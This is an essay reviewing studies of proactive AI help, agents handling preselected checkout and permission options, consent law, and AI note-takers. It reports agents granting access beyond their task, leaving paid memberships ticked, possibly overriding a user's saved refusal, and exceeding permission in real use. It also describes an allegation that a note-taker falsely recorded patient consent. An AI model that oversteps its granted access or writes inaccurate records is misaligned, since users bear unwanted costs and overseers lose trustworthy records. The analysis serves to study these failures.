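Some assistants offer help before anyone asks for it. In the first experiment in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (Harari and Amir, 2025), 761 American workers imagined preparing a presentation for a client. Some imagined asking ChatGPT for help, while others imagined a message from it that began "Hey, let me help you with this". Those who imagined the unrequested offer agreed more with statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence". Their average willingness to accept the help was 4.9, compared with 5.4 among those who imagined asking. Unrequested help from a human colleague also made people feel less competent.

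The second experiment, with 571 people, compared an assistant that offered to help and waited for an answer with one that had already drafted the presentation. Both made people feel more threatened than help they had requested did, and the two did not differ significantly. This suggests that adding "Would you like me to proceed?" does not stop unrequested help from feeling threatening.

However, the effects were small, and the participants were reacting to a description rather than using a program. Asking first also lets the user stop an action before it happens, which the questionnaire did not measure. An agent that asks before writing to a client may be just as annoying as one that doesn't, but the user can still keep the message from being sent.

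Timing also seems to affect whether people accept an AI's offers. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed 15 professional programmers for five days while an assistant in their code editor made 229 unrequested offers to improve their code. The programmers accepted 52% of offers made at a natural break, such as after they had saved finished work to the project's history. They dismissed 62% of offers made in the middle of a task, so they accepted at most 38% of those.

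One of those mid-task moments was just after a programmer had declined an AI edit. The designers reasoned that someone who rejects an edit may want a different one. That is sometimes true, but the assistant was in effect responding to a refusal with another offer. The study can't separate the effects of timing and content, because the assistant offered different kinds of help at different moments.

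*Oops, Not Now* (2026), a small study of a game's help assistant, found that four of ten players disliked the assistant's interruptions. They rarely objected to the advice itself, and several valued its explanations when they had asked for them. One complained that it "was telling me the answer before I asked it".

A mail program could apply these findings by offering to summarise a thread only after the user has finished reading her new messages, and by not offering again if she says no. None of the studies lasted long enough to show whether people get used to unrequested help or come to resent it more.

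### Agents that meet a preset

An agent that shops or changes settings for somebody will meet the same presets and misleading buttons that people do. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) compared five agents with 29 people on 55 live websites. A browser extension altered the pages as they loaded, for example by adding a preselected paid membership. The agents attempted 313 tasks, such as ordering a pizza, and each person did 10 to 20. Of the 29 people, 25 thought the websites themselves had added the tricks.

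Overall, people avoided the dark patterns 67.5% of the time and the agents between 62% and 68%. Both coped well with buttons of unequal prominence and wording meant to induce guilt, but badly with presets. People avoided presets 44% of the time, while the agents ranged from 13% (one running on Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 37% (one running on GPT-5). Each agent met only about thirty presets, and its difference from people could be due to chance. The people tested were young, well educated and used to shopping online, so others might have done worse.

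OpenAI's agent often stopped to ask for permission, and a program standing in for the user replied "yes" every time. The agent avoided only 24% of presets, but it might have avoided more if a person had read its questions and sometimes said no.

A preset can also lead an agent to give away more access than a task needs. *Visual Authority Drift* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, November 2026) tested agents on tasks involving things such as photos, files or a location. The agents could grant the minimum access the task required, broader access, or none. The researchers changed only which option the screen preselected. The table gives the share of cases in which each agent chose the minimum.

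| Agent | Minimum preselected | Neutral screen | Broad access preselected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 96% | 82% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 72% | 12% |
| GPT6-Luna | 100% | 88% | 46% |

These default effects are larger than most that researchers have measured in people. With broad access preselected, the agents still completed at least 92% of the tasks. A user who checked only whether the task was done would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

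When the screen preselected "deny", GPT6-Luna and the larger Qwen model chose the minimum about as often as they did on a neutral screen, so they were not simply keeping whatever was preselected. One explanation is that they change a preset only when it gets in the way of the task. Changing it was correct in this test because the task needed the access. But a preselected "deny" can look the same as a refusal that the user chose and saved earlier. An agent that sees only the screen can't tell them apart, and may override the user's refusal in order to finish her task.

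When broad access was preselected, GPT6-Luna chose correctly every time if told to work out the minimum access needed and check its choice against it. With the same instruction, the Qwen models chose correctly only 52% and 38% of the time. A second check by a model that read the options as plain text and never saw the screen worked better, with all three agents choosing correctly at least 98% of the time. But the smaller Qwen model still did poorly with this check when a task needed two permissions at once.

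Agents also grant unnecessary requests that have no preset. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) describes 1,072 trials in which four models received Android-style permission requests during ordinary phone tasks. In one trial, a clock app requested microphone access to let the user stop an alarm by voice, although the task was only to set an alarm. GPT-5 granted 26% of the requests that its task did not require, and Gemini 3 Flash granted 69%.

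The researchers then added one sentence telling the models to consider whether the task needed the permission. Gemini's unnecessary grants fell to 23%, and it still granted 94% of the necessary ones. GPT-5's unnecessary grants fell to 3%, but its necessary grants also fell, from 68% to 35%. An agent that fails to grant most of the permissions it needs will soon annoy its user, who may then give it blanket permission.

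The app's name also affected whether the models granted its requests. During a calendar task, they granted a request from the calendar app in 26 of 32 trials, but never granted the same request when it appeared to come from a music app. The models seem to have relied on the name more than on whether the task needed the access, though some suspicion of an unrelated app is sensible. A company that adds an AI feature to a familiar program might benefit from this, because the feature's requests would carry the program's name.

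Agents exceed their permission in real use as well as in controlled tests. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to do more than was meant.

### Has the user agreed to what her agent accepted?

Suppose a woman asks an agent to order a pizza, and the checkout page has a box for a paid membership already ticked. The agent orders the pizza and leaves the box ticked. The restaurant can then point to the completed form as evidence that she agreed to the membership, although she has never heard of it.

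Under the law of agency, which developed for human agents, an agent's acts bind the person he works for if she authorised them or led the other side to believe that she had. In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), the philosopher Samir Chopra and the lawyer Laurence White proposed applying similar rules to software. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, electronic agents can already form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did.

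She probably owes the restaurant for the pizza, which is sensible because no business could deal with agents if their users could disown every order. The membership is different because she didn't ask for it, and the restaurant has weaker grounds for thinking she did. The restaurant ticked the box by default, so a tick still there at checkout shows only that nobody removed it.

Consent to the use of personal data is even harder for an agent to give. In *Planet49*, the pre-ticked box was a problem because nobody could tell whether the person had noticed it. An agent's log might show that the agent noticed the box, but European law requires informed consent from the person herself. There is a fair case that she gave it if she told the agent in advance to accept a particular kind of tracking, but not if she only asked it to order a pizza.

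Companies could reduce the problem by treating a preset that an agent leaves unchanged as no answer. Developers could also train agents to remove optional extras unless users have asked for them. Users would sometimes miss a useful offer, but they could add it later, which is usually easier than cancelling a membership they don't know about.

An agent could also make refusing easier. A user could tell it once to decline optional AI features, and it could then find the settings in each of her programs, even those four pages deep. The results for presets suggest that she should check its work for now.

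### Patients and people in meetings

Some AI features record people who have no setting that lets them decline. A medical note-taker listens to a visit and drafts the doctor's notes, and a meeting recorder transcribes everyone on a call. Both can be useful. A doctor who isn't typing can look at the patient. Many patients would probably agree to the recording if asked.

In a proposed class action filed in California in November 2025, a patient alleges that Sharp HealthCare, a hospital group in San Diego, recorded visits with an AI note-taker without patients' consent. California law generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent before anyone records it. The complaint also alleges that the generated notes falsely stated that patients had been told about the recording and had agreed to it.

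If the claim about the notes is true, the false record of consent is worse than a failure to ask. A patient who was never asked can normally point to the lack of any record that she agreed, but with a false record she has to disprove her own consent, perhaps months later and against a medical document.

The software might insert such a sentence into every note from a template. Or the model might write it because many medical notes contain something similar, just as it might add "no known allergies" to a note about a patient whom nobody had asked about allergies. A hospital can delete a line from a template, but it would have to test a model for this, for example by giving it transcripts of visits in which nobody mentions recording and counting how many of the notes claim consent.

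A safer design would keep the model away from the consent record. The doctor would ask, the patient would answer, and one of them would press a button that saves the answer and the time. The note-taker would not start without this record. The doctor might still press the button without asking, but the hospital could then find out who made the false entry.

A lawsuit filed in federal court in California in August 2025 alleges that Otter.ai, whose assistant joins online meetings and transcribes them, recorded people who had no Otter account and had not consented, and used the recordings to train its models. An on-screen notice may not settle whether people consented, because a job applicant who sees that the interviewer is recording may not feel able to object. The person who turned on the recorder is in a better position to raise the issue, and can ask for permission before the meeting starts.

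### Whether a refusal lasts

None of these tests measures whether a model respects a refusal in a later session or after an update. Sturgeon and colleagues scored replies to single messages and left longer relationships to future work. De Freitas and colleagues opened a new account or conversation for every farewell, and Guo and colleagues began each task in a fresh browser session. Separating trials this way stops one from affecting the next, but it also means there is no earlier refusal for the model to respect or ignore.

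A test of whether refusals last would need a simulated user who returns over several weeks. On the first day, she could tell the mail assistant that she doesn't want it to suggest replies. She could then ask for help with other things while the researchers counted how often it suggested a reply anyway. They could later replace the model with its successor, as an update would, and keep counting. A second simulated user who had never refused would show how often the assistant suggests replies when nobody has declined them.

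The researchers should run the test with and without a record of her refusal in the operator's instructions. If the suggestions return only when the record is missing, the operator can fix the problem by storing it. If they return even when the record is there, the developer has to correct the model's failure to follow it.
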